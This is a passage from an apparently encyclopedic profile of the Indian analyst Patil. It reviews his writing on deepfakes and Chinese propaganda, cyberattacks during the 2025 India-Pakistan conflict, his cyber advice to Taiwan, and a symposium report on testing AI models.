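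Patil and Gouri warned that AI had made false content quick and cheap to produce. In May 2023, several Indian television channels had broadcast a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. A year earlier, a video had appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his troops to surrender, but it was crude enough for viewers to spot as a fake. Patil and Gouri also described the "liar's dividend", which lets a guilty person dismiss a real recording as fake because people know deepfakes exist. Some defendants tried this without success after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

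Their most dramatic example is a deepfake of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, which they write persuaded soldiers to attempt a coup in 2019. The example is unreliable because forensic analysts never established that anyone had altered the video. If the video was genuine, the episode is instead an example of the liar's dividend, since people who had heard of deepfakes refused to believe a real recording.

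Patil and Gouri thought China was the state to watch. It had already used AI-generated newsreaders in two propaganda videos, made with software from the British company Synthesia, though few people watched them. They also cited an American data company's claim that a Beijing firm was paying people in Punjab and in Jammu and Kashmir to record set phrases, and sending the recordings to China. They acknowledged that the purpose was unknown, but suggested the voices could help train deepfakes. Companies also collect such recordings for ordinary speech recognition, so this is weak evidence of a propaganda plan.

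They knew of no Chinese deepfake aimed at India but thought one might be "just a matter of time". They offered only a "proactive approach" as a remedy, and did not propose detection tools, labels for AI content, or checks at the television channels that had broadcast the Pentagon picture.

Deepfakes reached India during its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. In *From Missiles to Malware*, an article for the online magazine Taiwan Insight, Patil (2025) describes videos in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other leaders seemed to apologise for Operation Sindoor, as India called its military campaign. He blames Pakistan-based groups and social media accounts. Chinese state media helped spread Pakistan's propaganda, but he does not attribute any of the deepfakes to China. The 2023 warning was therefore right that deepfakes would be used against India but, on his evidence, wrong about who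 would use them first. He does not estimate how many Indians saw the videos or believed them.

The government set up an account on X to correct false reports and asked the platform to block more than 8,000 accounts. Patil nevertheless reports a common view that India had the military advantage but lost the contest over public perception.

Hacking also surged. By an Indian count, the country faced over 1.5 million cyberattacks after the Pahalgam attack, of which at least 150 reportedly succeeded. Patil compares the total with the 2.04 million incidents that India's emergency response team handled in all of 2024, but attempted attacks and incidents handled may not be comparable. Indian hacking groups retaliated against a Pakistani bank, an oil and gas company and the tax authority. Patil doubts that they achieved much beyond revenge.

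That makes his advice to Taiwan surprising. He says a defensive stance helps but an offensive one helps more, and he wants Taiwan to prepare a broad cyber campaign against China. Yet in his own account, India mostly concentrated on defence, and the attacks by Indian hackers had little military value. He also recommends a "proactive offensive disinformation strategy" alongside media literacy and trusted news. He may mean a strategy against disinformation, but if he means that Taiwan should spread its own, it would damage the trust in news that he wants to build.

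### AI rivalry, testing and nuclear weapons

Patil has also discussed AI in columns for the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. He published *US-China AI rivalry: Lessons for India* in February 2025 and *Iran war's quiet warning: AI is rewriting the nuclear rulebook* in April 2026. With the second column, he extended his interest in military technology from propaganda to nuclear weapons.

Between the two columns he wrote *Securing the Digital Frontier* (2026) for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF). It is a report on a panel at a symposium that ORF held with ECSSR, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates. He recorded what the speakers said, so the opinions in it are theirs.

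The speakers said there was no universally accepted way to test whether an AI model can be trusted. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is common but gives false comfort if they miss some. Buyers therefore often judge a model by its certificates or by whether it comes from the United States or China. The speakers thought this was a particular problem in poorer countries that rely on foreign models. Many of these countries' historical records exist only on paper, so developers cannot train models on them, and health models tend to focus more on diseases such as cancer than on malaria.

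To reduce these risks, the speakers suggested using local data centres and testing with synthetic data, which would avoid exposing real people's information. They doubted that a single global standard for AI cybersecurity would work, and preferred standards for particular uses, shaped by the market, because compliance costs companies money. They still recommended standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, which is consistent if countries can choose the ones that suit them. A market seems less likely to correct the neglect of malaria, since the patients who most need better models have the least money.

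The panel's caution about common rules also contrasts with Patil's work on the Quad, in which he and his co-authors argue that shared standards would lower the cost of compliance. The two positions concern different rules, and Patil does not indicate in his report whether he agreed with the speakers.

A search found no signed articles or quoted comments by Patil on AI-enabled hacking, including Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, though the subject is directly relevant to the old industrial control systems he has warned about since 2014. Other Indian analysts have written about it. *The Making of a Mythos*, published by the New Delhi defence institute MP-IDSA, calls on India to update or replace the ageing systems in its critical infrastructure.

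The search also found no discussion by Patil of people losing control of AI, or of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2023 he and Gouri mentioned that AI researchers had called for a halt to the development of advanced systems, but they presented this as a response to disinformation. The symposium report covers the related problems of malfunctions and weak testing, but not systems that act against their operators' wishes. Judging by its title, the nuclear column is the most likely exception, since any use of AI in nuclear decisions raises the question of how much control people keep.

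### Interviews and press

Besides his columns on AI for Deccan Herald, Patil wrote there in 2025 about Operation Sindoor, Pakistan's military diplomacy and China's hold over rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. A search of news reports found no dated quotations from him.

His most substantial known interview is *Indian Intelligence & Cyber*, an episode of SpyCast, the podcast of the International Spy Museum in Washington. The episode is undated, but he recorded it after his book came out and while he was still a Senior Fellow. He and the host discussed India's cybersecurity, its relations with China and Pakistan, and how it divides intelligence work among its agencies.

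Patil began his discussion of China with history, saying that India and China became modern states at about the same time, India with independence in 1947 and China with the Communist victory in 1949. He said their early relations were so friendly that Indians had a popular slogan, "Hindi Chini Bhai Bhai" ("Indians and Chinese are brothers"), but that the relationship had begun to deteriorate by the late 1950s.
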